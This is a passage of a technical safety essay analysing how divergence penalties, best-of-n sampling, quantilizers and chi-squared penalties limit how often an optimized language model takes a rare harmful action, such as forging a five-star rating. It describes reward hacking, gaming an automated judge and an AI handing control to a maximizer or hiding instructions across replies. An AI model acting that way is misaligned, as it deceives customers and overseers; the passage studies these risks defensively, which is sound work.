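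By Pinsker's inequality, a KL limit of 0.02 nats also keeps total variation distance to at most 0.1. But if the imitator is perfect, the KL limit keeps the probability of H at zero. If the imitator's probability β(H) is one in a million, the KL limit lets the probability of H reach about 0.3 percent, while the total variation limit alone lets it reach 10 percent. Moving a tenth of a percentage point of probability to an action adds the same amount to total variation whichever action it is, but it adds much more to KL if the imitator gave that action almost no probability.

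Soft-SPIBB instead avoids the problem by limiting, in each state, the sum of e(a) · |π(a) − β(a)| over actions, where e(a) is larger for actions with fewer records. This would be a total variation limit if the weights were equal. When they differ, the exchange in the proof of Theorem 2 can fail, because moving probability to a better but rarely recorded action may exceed the limit. The weights discourage the kind of shift that H requires, though they reflect how little is known about an action's consequences, not whether people would approve of it.

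Language model training has recently begun to use limits on total variation. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes DPPO, a variant of the standard algorithm PPO. PPO stops reinforcing a sampled token once its probability has risen by more than a set percentage. DPPO instead blocks updates that would push the model further from its old version once the total variation or KL divergence between the old and new next-token distributions passes a threshold. As *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* explains, PPO's ratio of the sampled token's new probability to its old one gives only a one-sample view of how the whole distribution has changed.

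The choice of divergence makes a large difference for a rare harmful token. If H is a single token and its probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, PPO's ratio is 1,000, well above the 1.1 at which Cohen and colleagues' agents stopped reinforcing a token. The total variation distance is 0.001, so a threshold of 0.01 would allow the update and leave room for nine more of the same size. Theorem 2 doesn't apply directly to DPPO, because DPPO measures distance from the policy that generated the latest samples and is meant to keep learning stable. But a developer who adopts a total variation threshold for stability shouldn't count on it to prevent rare actions from becoming much more common.

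## Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers on a learned imitator

Developers can cap the ratio π/β, which keeps rare actions rare, without further training the imitator. They draw several complete responses from β and use the reward only to choose among them.

### Two ways to select a response

*Best-of-n sampling* has three steps:

1. Draw n independent responses from β.
2. Score each one with the reward function, or with a model that predicts the reward.
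3. Return the response with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

A *quantilizer* ranks the actions β might take by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones until their total probability under β reaches a fraction q, and samples from β restricted to those actions. If the last action would push the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer samples from the highest-scoring 1 percent of the imitator's probability mass.

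Both procedures obey the same inequality, with C = n for best-of-n and C = 1/q for the quantilizer:

π(A) ≤ C · β(A) for every event A

Best-of-n can return a response in A only if at least one of the n draws is in A. Each draw is in A with probability β(A), so the probability that at least one is in A is at most n · β(A). This argument doesn't use the scores, so the bound holds for any rule that chooses among n draws. For the quantilizer, the proof in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers one action at a time. The quantilizer gives an action a probability β(a)/q if it is above the boundary, at most β(a)/q if it is on the boundary, and zero otherwise.

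A language model has too many possible responses to rank them all, but sampling can approximate a quantilizer. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) draw N responses and return a random one from the top N/C, rounded up. This is best-of-C when N = C, and it approaches the exact quantilizer as N grows. For C = 100, the chance of returning a response from outside the top 1 percent falls from 37 percent with 100 draws to about 4 percent with 10,000. For any N, no response becomes more than C times as likely as it was under the imitator, because each draw has at most a C/N chance of being returned.

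In the shop, H is certain to get five stars, so a good scoring model ranks it above every honest reply. Best-of-100 then returns H whenever H is among the 100 draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰, or about once in 10,000 conversations. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses H about as often.

### The same KL divergence without a cap

Measured by KL, best-of-100 is a long way from the imitator. Suppose no two responses tie, and let u be the share of β's responses that score no higher than the one returned. For a single draw from β, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For best-of-n, its density is n · u^(n−1), which is also the ratio π/β. The average of log u is then −1/n, so

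KL(π‖β) = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100, the formula gives 3.6 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if β has two equally likely responses, the divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that n draws rarely include the same one twice.

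By the two-outcome inequality, a policy with a KL budget of 3.6 nats and no cap can take H 31 percent of the time, about 3,000 times as often as best-of-100.

| Policy | Largest ratio π/β | KL(π‖β), nats | π(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 3.6 | 0.0001 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.0001 |
| Worst case under a KL limit alone | 306,000 | 3.6 | 0.31 |

Suppose instead that the developers want to keep π(H) below 1 percent. With a KL bound alone, they must keep divergence over the whole episode to 0.08 nats. With a cap, they can use best-of-10,000, which may diverge from β by up to 8.2 nats. The capped policy can therefore change its ordinary behavior a great deal while H stays rare.

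The number of draws also limits how often H is taken when a KL penalty is too weak to do so. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a variant that chooses among n draws with probability proportional to exp(score/λ). As n grows, this variant approaches the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem. In the shop, that solution takes H in 55 percent of conversations when λ = 0.05, but the soft version with 100 draws takes H in at most one conversation in 10,000. The paper's bound on the shortfall in reward drops to one half only at about 546,000 draws.

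### A triangle inequality with multipliers

The hockey-stick divergence E_γ(P‖Q), the largest value of P(A) − γQ(A) over all events, suits a ratio cap exactly. If π never makes an event more than C times as likely as β does, then E_C(π‖β) = 0. Liu, Cuff and Verdú prove that this divergence has its own triangle inequality, in which the multipliers γ₁ and γ₂ are at least 1:

E_{γ₁γ₂}(P‖R) ≤ E_{γ₁}(P‖Q) + γ₁ · E_{γ₂}(Q‖R)

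To prove it, take any event A and add and subtract γ₁Q(A):

P(A) − γ₁γ₂R(A) = [ P(A) − γ₁Q(A) ] + γ₁ · [ Q(A) − γ₂R(A) ]

The first bracket is at most E_{γ₁}(P‖Q), and the second is at most E_{γ₂}(Q‖R). Choosing the event that maximizes the left side completes the proof. The paper assumes that R gives positive probability to every outcome that has positive probability under P or Q. The proof doesn't need this assumption, so the inequality still holds when τ(H) = 0, which makes KL(π‖τ) infinite.

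Now let P be the optimized policy, Q the imitator and R the humans, with γ₁ = C and γ₂ = γ. The cap makes the first term zero, which leaves

π(A) ≤ C · ( γ · τ(A) + E_γ(β‖τ) )

E_γ(β‖τ) is at most the total variation distance, which ordinary log-loss training bounds. The imitator can therefore come first here, even though that order made the KL chain fail.

In the running example, the total variation distance between β and τ is one in a million. With C = 100 and γ = 1, the inequality bounds π(H) by one in 10,000, which is almost exactly its true value.

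Developers who know only that KL(τ‖β) is 10⁻⁶ would get a limit of 7 percent from Pinsker's inequality. Hellinger distance does much better. Squaring √β(A) ≤ √τ(A) + D_H(β,τ), and using the fact that (x + y)² is at most 2x² + 2y², shows that E₂(β‖τ) is at most 2 · D_H²(β,τ). Therefore

π(A) ≤ 2C · ( τ(A) + D_H²(β,τ) )

The squared Hellinger distance is at most KL(τ‖β), so this limits π(H) to 2 in 10,000. The factor of 2 is unnecessary if humans never do A, because β(A) is then at most D_H²(β,τ).

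### How the cap can grow with the data

Let m be the number of demonstrations, since n now counts draws. The sample bound in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* limits D_H²(β,τ) to 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/m, so for every event A that humans never bring about,

π(A) ≤ 2C · log(|Π|/δ) / m

To keep all such events below a probability ε, the developers can set

C = ε · m / ( 2 · log(|Π|/δ) )

The largest safe n grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations. With 1,000 candidate policies and δ = 0.05, a 1 percent limit allows best-of-505 with a million demonstrations and best-of-505,000 with a billion. When the Hellinger chain had to rely on a KL budget, a million demonstrations and a budget of only 0.01 nats gave a limit of 1.1 percent.

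Developers could also select before imitating, by training only on the top fraction q of the demonstrations. This leaves q · m examples, so the bound on the new imitator's error grows by a factor of 1/q. The final limit on π(A) is the same as for a quantilizer applied to the original imitator, provided the candidates include the humans' filtered behavior.

The proportional growth depends on new conversations resembling the demonstrations. After the first complaint about a new product, a Bayesian imitator may still give H a probability of about 2⁻²⁰, no matter how many old complaints it has seen. Best-of-100 would still keep the probability of H near one in 10,000, which is an advantage over a budget of 14 nats. But a developer who raised C to a million because the archive had grown would lose that protection.

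### What the cap costs

Optimization can multiply the humans' own mistakes, as well as the imitator's, up to the cap. If the staff insult a customer once in 10,000 conversations and insults score well, best-of-100 sampling can insult about 1 percent of customers even with perfect imitation.

The cap also has to cover a whole episode. Suppose, as before, that H requires six consecutive choices, each with probability 1/10 under β. Best-of-10 over complete responses keeps H to at most one in 100,000. If the developers instead apply best-of-10 at every choice, with a scorer that favors each step toward H, each step succeeds 65 percent of the time and H occurs in 7.6 percent of conversations. The six per-step caps of 10 multiply to a cap of one million for the whole conversation. Selecting in stages is tempting because, as Beirami and colleagues report, choosing block by block generally achieves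 similar trade-offs between reward and KL with a tenth as many samples.

The limit on H also applies to useful behavior. Best-of-100 solves a problem 63 percent of the time if β solves it once in 100 attempts, but only 1 percent of the time if β solves it once in 10,000. Sriraman and Block prove that methods that can only draw and score samples cannot avoid this limit, even with perfect scores. Reinforcement learning is not bound by it, so it can make rare solutions common, which is much of its appeal, but it can also make H common.

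Long tasks make this problem worse. A response that needs 20 good decisions, each with probability 1/2 under the imitator, has about the same probability as H.

Developers can also lose the cap by accident. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta trained its language model Llama 2 further on best-of-n outputs. If training reproduces those outputs perfectly, a second round of best-of-100 amounts to best-of-10,000, and a third to best-of-1,000,000, which selects H 63 percent of the time. Rewriting the prompt changes β, so no cap relative to the old β applies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which one prompt revision raised the pass rate on an automated judge's test from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The revision copied vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

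### Taylor's case for quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the argument. A system that maximizes a score may find a solution its operators never intended, such as making money on the stock market by a strategy that happens to crash it. The operators can't list everything that might go wrong, but they may have a distribution of ordinary actions, for instance one weighted by how likely a person is to take each action. A quantilizer uses the score to choose among these actions and is unlikely to do anything bizarre.

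Let c(a) be the harm that action a causes and the score ignores, with c(a) never negative. Multiplying π(a) ≤ β(a)/q by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

average harm under π ≤ (1/q) · average harm under β

The operators don't need to know c. Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee for every possible c has a higher expected score. If only one action a causes harm, the guarantee requires π(a) ≤ β(a)/q. Because a could be any action, this limit applies to all of them. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score within these limits by giving each action as much probability as allowed, starting with the highest-scoring, until no probability is left.

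By this standard, best-of-n is slightly inefficient because its density ratio to β reaches the cap of n only at the top of the ranking. Without ties, best-of-100 outscores a fresh draw from β 99.0 percent of the time, compared with 99.5 percent for the quantilizer with the same cap.

With a learned imitator, the base distribution is only approximately human. The staff never cause harm through H, but β does in one conversation per million. If one forged rating does as much harm as 10,000 good replies do good, best-of-100 can lose the value of one good reply per conversation on average. A guarantee relative to the humans therefore needs both a small imitation error and an upper limit on how bad a single action can be.

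#### Objections and replies

One objection is that an agent with modest aims might still build a maximizer, since that would easily meet them. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if the base distribution treats handing over control as bizarre. The ratio cap makes the reply precise, because π can hand over control at most C times as often as β does. The reply is good when people almost never hand over control, but it would be weaker for an imitator trained on people who routinely delegate work to other AI systems.

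Taylor acknowledged a second problem, which arises when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Suppose half of the staff's replies about a faulty charger include a safety warning. The score doesn't measure the effect of these warnings, but each one does 10 units of good and each missing warning does 10 units of harm, so the average is zero. If customers prefer shorter replies, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 may choose only replies without the warning, each doing 10 units of harm. The cap still holds but doesn't prevent this, because it lets any reply become up to twice as common, and half of the replies already lacked the warning.

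Carey works out when a quantilizer gives the best guarantee, which requires that the humans' behavior be acceptable on average by the standard the score leaves out. A quantilizer is best if the score can only overstate performance, or understates it by at most a fixed amount. If the omitted value has a lower limit but no upper one, either pure imitation or pure optimization gives a better guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

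Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, because the caps on individual decisions multiply. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses this by assuming that the harms of different decisions are independent. Under this assumption, it finds the best policy in a finite decision process in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The assumption is reasonable for forged ratings, since each does its own damage. It would fail if a system spread instructions for another program over a thousand harmless-looking replies.

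A quantilizer keeps the very top of the ranking, where exploits such as H are most likely to be. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* explains that keeping the top is best under one assumption about how the score's errors grow. If they grow faster than assumed, removing the top can be better. In the shop, discarding the top 0.001 percent would eliminate H, but finding that boundary by sampling would take at least 100,000 draws per complaint.

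#### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a walking robot earned reward for leaning forward. People supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per task, and the quantilizers learned by imitating the top-scoring demonstrations. In all three tasks, reinforcement learning got high scores but performed badly by the true standard, and the quantilizers did better.

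The quantilizers substantially outperformed plain imitation only on the walking robot, at q = 0.01, which leaves about 38 demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task in which Taylor's guarantee applied. That guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, but these networks had to learn from a small sample, so the result reflects imitation error more than a failure of the theorem.

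### Guarantees when the score is wrong

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how good the selected response is when the scoring model makes mistakes. They assume that the model's squared error is small on average over β's responses, and prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal if the policy one wants to match has a bounded ratio to β. Under weaker conditions it is not optimal, and its true reward declines for large n. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as they drew more samples. Their remedy penalizes the chi-squared divergence, which is stricter than KL but less strict than a cap on the ratio.

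Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion by measuring the *win rate*, the chance that a response is truly better than a fresh draw from β. Let ε be the share of pairs of β's responses that the scoring model ranks wrongly, and let T be the policy to match. Up to constant factors, best-of-n falls short of T's win rate by at most

n · ε · log(1/ε) + E_k(T‖β), where k = n / log(1/ε)

The first term comes from the ratio cap, because selection can make the scoring model's mistakes at most n times as common. The second is the part of T's behavior that is too rare under β to show up in n draws. A matching lower bound shows that no method of selecting from samples can do much better in general.

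They also consider the policy that maximizes the average score minus a penalty equal to E_M(π‖β) times the largest possible reward. The solution is β restricted to its top 1/M by score, which is Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M. Its shortfall is at most about M · ε + E_M(T‖β) + 1/N, where N is the number of draws. Extra draws therefore only improve the guarantee, whereas in best-of-n they also raise the cap.

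These results concern quality and have little bearing on H. In a win rate, a forged rating and a clumsy apology each count as one lost comparison. Sriraman and Block point out that rare responses with extreme rewards barely affect the win rate, which is why their conclusion differs from that of Huang, Block and colleagues. Win rates judged by the scoring model itself are even less informative. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), best-of-n beats the base model at a rate of n/(n + 1) on that measure, while its loss of true reward can grow roughly as √n.

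A small cap doesn't guarantee good average quality either. In an example from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), β's scores x are uniform between 0 and 1, and true quality is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), so it peaks at a score of about 0.92 and falls to zero at a score of 1. Average quality under best-of-n is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). It is 3.6 times as high with 12 or 13 draws as with one, but by 156 draws it is back to its one-draw level. The loss comes from the top few percent of scores, not from rare actions becoming common. β reaches those scores often enough that a cap of 156 doesn't keep π away from them.

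## Chi-squared and other Rényi penalties

Rényi divergences with orders between 1 and infinity are stricter than KL but less strict than a cap on π/β. They obey a weak triangle inequality, in which two divergences bound a third if both are known at higher orders than the third. Using it to bound the divergence of π from τ requires a bound on the imitator's divergence from the humans, which human data cannot certify. A Rényi limit on the optimizer alone is easier to arrange, and at order 2 it already keeps rare actions fairly rare.

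### Why the order rises along the chain

For an order α above 1, the definition of Rényi divergence gives

e^( (α−1) · D_α(π‖τ) ) = Σ π^α · τ^(1−α)

To bring in the imitator, multiply and divide by a power of β, where p can be any number above 1:

Σ π^α · τ^(1−α) = Σ [ π^α / β^(α−1/p) ] · [ β^(α−1/p) / τ^(α−1) ]

Hölder's inequality bounds a sum of products f · g by (Σ f^p)^(1/p) · (Σ g^q)^(1/q), where q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. Raising the brackets to the powers p and q turns each sum into one that defines a Rényi divergence. Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 then gives

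D_α(π‖τ) ≤ (α − 1/p)/(α − 1) · D_{pα}(π‖β) + D_{q(α−1/p)}(β‖τ)

Mironov proves this as Proposition 11, for distributions that give positive probability to the same outcomes.

Both orders on the right are higher than α. The ratio π/τ is the product of π/β and β/τ, and both factors may be large for the same actions. Two separate divergences don't reveal whether that happens, so the inequality has to allow for it, and it does so by using higher powers, which give more weight to large ratios. The choice of p decides which link bears more of the cost:

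- As p approaches 1, D_α(π‖τ) ≤ D_α(π‖β) + D_∞(β‖τ).
- At p = 2, D_α(π‖τ) ≤ (α − 1/2)/(α − 1) · D_{2α}(π‖β) + D_{2α−1}(β‖τ).
- As p goes to infinity, D_α(π‖τ) ≤ α/(α − 1) · D_∞(π‖β) + D_α(β‖τ).

Best-of-n sampling caps the ratio π/β at n, so D_∞(π‖β) is at most log n and D_2(π‖τ) is at most 2 log n + D_2(β‖τ).

For KL, α has to approach 1, and the multiplier on the optimizer's divergence then grows without limit unless p approaches 1 as well. Altschuler and Chewi (2024), in *Shifted Composition III*, let both approach 1 at the same rate and obtain

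KL(π‖τ) ≤ 2 · KL(π‖β) + D_2(β‖τ)

This is also Agrawal's inequality at α = 1, and it has a short direct proof. KL(π‖τ) equals KL(π‖β) plus the average under π of log(β/τ). That log ratio is the sum of log(π/β) and log(β²/(πτ)). The average of log(π/β) is KL(π‖β) again, which gives the factor of 2. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log(β²/(πτ)) is at most the logarithm of Σ β²/τ, which is D_2(β‖τ).

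### When the humans take H even more rarely

Suppose β(H) is one in a million and the optimizer raises the probability of H to 1 percent, making KL(π‖β) 0.082 nats. The chained bound on KL(π‖τ) then depends on how often people take H.

| τ(H) | KL(β‖τ), nats | D_2(β‖τ), nats | Bound on KL(π‖τ) | Actual KL(π‖τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.000004 | 0.0001 | 0.164 | 0.128 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000008 | 0.01 | 0.174 | 0.174 |
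| 10⁻¹² | 0.000013 | 0.69 | 0.857 | 0.220 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000017 | 4.6 | 4.78 | 0.266 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The bound is excellent while the imitator overstates the probability of H by a factor of up to ten thousand. Beyond that it worsens quickly, because D_2 contains the term β(H)²/τ(H), which grows a hundredfold with each row. KL(β‖τ) barely changes over the same range.

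The bound on π(H) is weaker when the humans are safer. When τ(H) = 10⁻⁸, KL(π‖τ) is at most 0.164 nats, which limits π(H) to 1.3 percent. When τ(H) = 10⁻¹⁴, the KL bound rises to 4.78 nats, which allows π(H) to reach 16 percent. A developer who knows β(H) would get a tighter bound by applying the two-outcome inequality to π and β, which gives 1 percent in every row. The chain is more useful for events nobody has thought to check, since a single value of D_2(β‖τ) covers all of them.

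Even when π equals β, the bound remains at D_2(β‖τ), although KL(π‖τ) is then only KL(β‖τ). Chewi and Wibisono (2026), in *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information*, prove an alternative without this defect:

KL(π‖τ) ≤ KL(π‖β) + KL(β‖τ) + ( 2 + D_2(β‖τ) ) · √χ²(π‖β)

Chewi and Wibisono needed this bound to track the errors of an approximate sampling algorithm. KL(π‖τ) equals KL(π‖β) + KL(β‖τ) + Σ (π − β) · log(β/τ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the last term by √χ²(π‖β) times the root mean square of log(β/τ) under β, which Chewi and Wibisono show is at most 2 + D_2(β‖τ).

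Their inequality is better for very small steps. If τ(H) = 10⁻¹⁴ and the optimizer raises the probability of H only from 1 to 11 in a million, the bound is 0.07 nats, compared with 4.6 from the earlier formula and a true value of 0.0002. For the rise to 1 percent, their bound is much worse, at more than 20 nats, because χ²(π‖β) is about 100. Neither formula helps if τ(H) = 0.

### Group privacy

Differential privacy has used this kind of chain successfully. It is a standard for publishing database statistics with random noise added, so that including or removing one person's record hardly changes the distribution of the published result. Mironov's version limits the Rényi divergence between the results from any two databases that differ in one record. To find how much the result could reveal about a family of two, we compare the database with both of their records to the one with neither.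 These differ in two records, but each differs in only one from the database with a single family member's record, so the chain goes through that database.

Let ε be the limit at order α, and call the databases with two, one and zero family records A, B and C. The case p = 2 gives

D_{α/2}(A‖C) ≤ (α − 1)/(α − 2) · D_α(A‖B) + D_{α−1}(B‖C) ≤ 3ε

for α of at least 4. So protecting two people instead of one halves the order and at most triples the divergence. Each further doubling of the group does the same. If the guarantee for one person is ε at order 64, eight people have a guarantee of 27ε at order 8. Under a limit on max-divergence, which is the original definition of differential privacy, eight people simply have 8ε. The loss of order is what makes long Rényi chains expensive.

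The privacy chain works because the designer chooses the noise and can bound every link, with the arguments in either order. A finite bound also guarantees that any result possible from one database is possible from its neighbors, so no outcome is like H. The developers of an imitator control the link between π and β in this way, but they do not control how people behave.

### Adding up over a conversation

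KL adds up over a conversation as an average over the histories that the first policy produces, so a large divergence in a rare situation adds very little. Rényi divergences above order 1 have no such rule. For two steps x and y, the sum in the definition is

Σ π(x)^α · β(x)^(1−α) · [ Σ π(y|x)^α · β(y|x)^(1−α) ]

The bracket depends on the history x, and the weights in front of it are larger where π has already departed from β. We therefore have to replace the bracket with its largest value to pull it out of the sum. Mironov proves the rule that then follows, which is that if D_α is at most ε₁ at the first step and at most ε₂ at the second after every possible history, it is at most ε₁ + ε₂ over both. As Altschuler and Chewi describe it, this rule differs from the one for KL by taking a supremum instead of an expectation.

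Suppose one complaint in a thousand mentions a lawyer. In those conversations π always gives a reply that has probability e^(−10) under β, and otherwise the two policies agree. After a lawyer is mentioned, the divergence is 10 nats at every order. Over the whole conversation, KL is only 0.01 nats, while D_2 is log(0.999 + 0.001 · e^10), or 3.1 nats, and the sum rule bounds it by 10. A limit on D_2 would therefore rule out a policy that behaves normally almost all the time and very differently in one rare situation, whereas a KL limit of 0.01 would allow it.

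The same property makes Rényi limits hard to satisfy for long texts. To keep D_2(π‖β) below 4.6 nats over a 300-token reply, the sum rule requires a limit of 0.015 nats per token in every context the policy can reach, however unusual.

For the link from β to τ, the rule requires a bound after every history that β can produce, including many that no person would. The optimizer may lead the conversation into those histories, as the silent teachers did in the Mixtral experiment. The archive contains no examples of what people do after them, and the human policy may be unclear there, since nobody has been in that situation.

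Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar (2026), in *Distribution-Dependent Improvements of McDiarmid's Inequality via Rényi Divergence*, point out that when the steps are independent under both distributions, Rényi divergences do add exactly. They also give an example that shows why orders below 1 are unsuitable for restraining an optimizer. Let β flip n fair coins, and let π do the same with probability 1/2 and otherwise produce n heads. KL(π‖β) rises by about 0.35 nats per coin, reaching about 346 nats at n = 1,000. The Rényi divergence of order 1/2 never exceeds 0.69 nats, however improbable n heads become under β.

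### Who can supply D_2(β‖τ)

To estimate D_2(β‖τ), a developer would draw responses from the imitator, compute β(a)/τ(a) for each, and average the ratios. The developer can get the samples and β(a) from the imitator, but τ(a), the probability that a human gives response a, is unknown. Log loss controls only the divergence in the opposite order, KL(τ‖β).

More demonstrations would not solve this, because any number of clean records is consistent with τ(H) = 0, which would make D_2(β‖τ) infinite. Samples can't establish a minimum rate above zero for an action that never appears in them. A finite value of D_2(β‖τ) must therefore come from an assumption about people, or from an imitator built so that it never greatly overstates how likely people are to take an action.

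Chen and colleagues note one exception, distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger teacher model. The teacher's log probabilities are available, so one can compute every term in the average. Standard language models also give every token a positive probability, so the ratio is never infinite.

Even then, sampling can badly underestimate the divergence. Suppose the student gives H probability 10⁻⁶ and the teacher gives it 10⁻¹⁴, so D_2(student‖teacher) is 4.6 nats. With 100,000 samples from the student, there is a 90 percent chance that none is H, in which case the estimate is near zero. Comparing the full next-token distributions at each step is more informative because it also shows the ratio for tokens the student didn't choose, but it covers only the histories that the developers visited.

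Distillation also moves the problem to the teacher. If the teacher learned from human text by log loss, its probability for H is as unreliable as any other imitator's. Chaining bounds from π through the student to the teacher shows that π resembles the teacher, but the divergence between the teacher and the humans still has its arguments in the wrong order.

### A chi-squared limit on the optimizer

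The developers can avoid D_2(β‖τ) altogether by applying the stricter divergence only to the optimizer. For any event H, write π as (π/√β) · √β and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the actions in H:

π(H) = Σ over H of (π/√β) · √β ≤ √( Σ π²/β ) · √β(H)

The sum Σ π²/β is 1 + χ²(π‖β), so

π(H) ≤ √( (1 + χ²(π‖β)) · β(H) )

If 1 + χ² = 100 and β(H) is one in a million, π(H) is at most 1 percent. Mironov states the bound for every order α above 1 as π(H) ≤ (e^(D_α(π‖β)) · β(H))^((α−1)/α). The table applies this bound with a divergence limit of 4.6 nats, or log 100, but uses the two-outcome inequality for KL.

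| Divergence limited to 4.6 nats | Limit on π(H) |
|---|---|
| KL (order 1) | 38% |
| Order 1.5 | 4.6% |
| Order 2 | 1% |
| Order 4 | 0.1% |
| Order 10 | 0.025% |
| Max-divergence (best-of-100) | 0.01% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first small increase in order. At order 2, the limit on π(H) is 38 times stricter than KL's but still 100 times looser than a ratio cap's.

The protection is also weaker, in relative terms, for rarer events. In Mironov's numerical example, D_10 is at most 0.1 nats. An event with probability one half can then rise only to 0.586, but an event with probability 0.001 can more than double, and one with probability one in a million can rise to 4.4 in a million. A developer therefore needs some idea of β(H) before deciding whether a limit is strict enough. Mironov also notes that the formula is loose when the divergence is close to zero. At χ² = 0, for instance,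 it allows π(H) = 0.001 even though π equals β. For order 2 the data-processing inequality gives the exact maximum:

π(H) ≤ β(H) + √( χ²(π‖β) · β(H) · (1 − β(H)) )

A χ² of 0.01 thus limits H to about one in 10,000.

#### A chain that log loss can support

The Hellinger distance provides the missing link to the humans. Substituting its bound on single events, √β(A) ≤ √τ(A) + D_H(β,τ), gives

π(A) ≤ √( 1 + χ²(π‖β) ) · ( √τ(A) + D_H(β,τ) )

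Developers can restrict χ²(π‖β) during optimization and reduce D_H(β,τ) by minimizing log loss. The resulting bound stays finite when τ(A) = 0, unlike the one from the weak triangle inequality.

In the earlier example with 1,000 candidate policies and a million demonstrations, D_H(β,τ) is at most 0.0045. To keep the probability of every event that people never bring about below 1 percent, developers can allow 1 + χ² to reach about 5 with a million demonstrations and about 5,000 with a billion. If they limited only KL, they could use the two-outcome inequality to justify a limit of 0.05 nats with a million demonstrations and 0.12 with a billion. So as long as new conversations resemble the demonstrations, developers can relax a chi-squared limit in proportion to the data, as they can a ratio cap, but they can relax a KL limit only slightly.

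### Chi-squared preference optimization

Researchers have proposed training with a chi-squared penalty for a different reason, to prevent a policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) studies training on a fixed set of n comparisons. For each prompt, the reference model β generates two responses and a person picks the better one. The paper assumes the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one response to another are e raised to the difference in their true rewards.

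A reward model fitted to such data is accurate on average over β's responses. Call its root-mean-square error under β ε. Once the policy moves to other responses, the error may be larger, but the Cauchy–Schwarz argument that limited π(H) limits this too:

average error under π ≤ ε · √( 1 + χ²(π‖β) )

The bound on H is the special case in which the error is 1 on H and 0 everywhere else.

No similar formula holds with KL in place of χ². If π concentrates on actions that β takes with total probability b, KL(π‖β) is log(1/b), while the error can be as large as ε/√b. If b is one in a million and ε = 0.001, a reward model that seems nearly perfect on β's responses could be wrong by 1 on π's. A KL penalty with λ = 0.05 would subtract only 0.69 from the reward, so a policy could gain by moving to responses whose reward comes entirely from the reward model's error.

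#### The change to the algorithm

Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared term to the usual objective:

J(π) − λ · [ χ²(π‖β)/2 + KL(π‖β) ]

Write z for the ratio π(a)/β(a). Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best policy satisfies

reward of a = λ · (z + log z) + constant

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the corresponding formula for a KL penalty alone, which has log z in place of z + log z. DPO treats λ log z as the model's implied reward and adjusts the model until these rewards fit the human choices. The new algorithm, χPO, replaces log z with z + log z and clips extreme differences in implied reward. The training procedure is otherwise the same, so the paper describes χPO as a one-line change to DPO.

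The KL term remains because a chi-squared penalty alone may make the best policy give some responses probability zero, and the formula that links rewards to ratios fails for those responses. The KL term's logarithm keeps every probability positive. Any positive weight on the KL term up to 1 gives the same theoretical guarantee.

The additional z has a large effect on rare actions. Both policies' probabilities add up to 1, so some action has a ratio z of at most 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, z + log z differs by at most 1/λ between any two actions, so z never exceeds 1 + 1/λ. At λ = 0.05 this limit is 21, compared with 485 million for a KL penalty alone.

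In the shop at λ = 0.05, the mixed-penalty solution takes H about 0.0012 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the KL solution. The mixed-penalty solution takes H 1 percent of the time only when λ falls to about 0.00007, while the KL solution does so at λ = 0.076.

An exact solution therefore satisfies a ratio cap, and the stronger guarantees for best-of-n sampling apply to it. A trained network only approximates the solution. If the developers know only the network's χ²(π‖β), they have to rely on the square-root bound.

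#### The guarantee

Let T be any policy the developers would like to match, R the largest possible reward and V a limit on differences in implied reward. Let |Π| be the number of candidate policies, which must include the best policy for the penalized objective. With probability at least 1 − δ and a suitable λ, Theorem 3.1 gives, up to a constant factor,

J(T) − J(π) ≤ V · e^(2R) · √( (1 + χ²(T‖β)) · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

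The number of comparisons needed is thus proportional to 1 + χ²(T‖β). If T always gives a response that β gives one time in a hundred, matching T takes about a hundred times as many comparisons as matching β. Matching a policy that always chose H would take a million times as many. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, when one response is much better than the other, a person almost always prefers it, so comparisons give little information about how much better it is.

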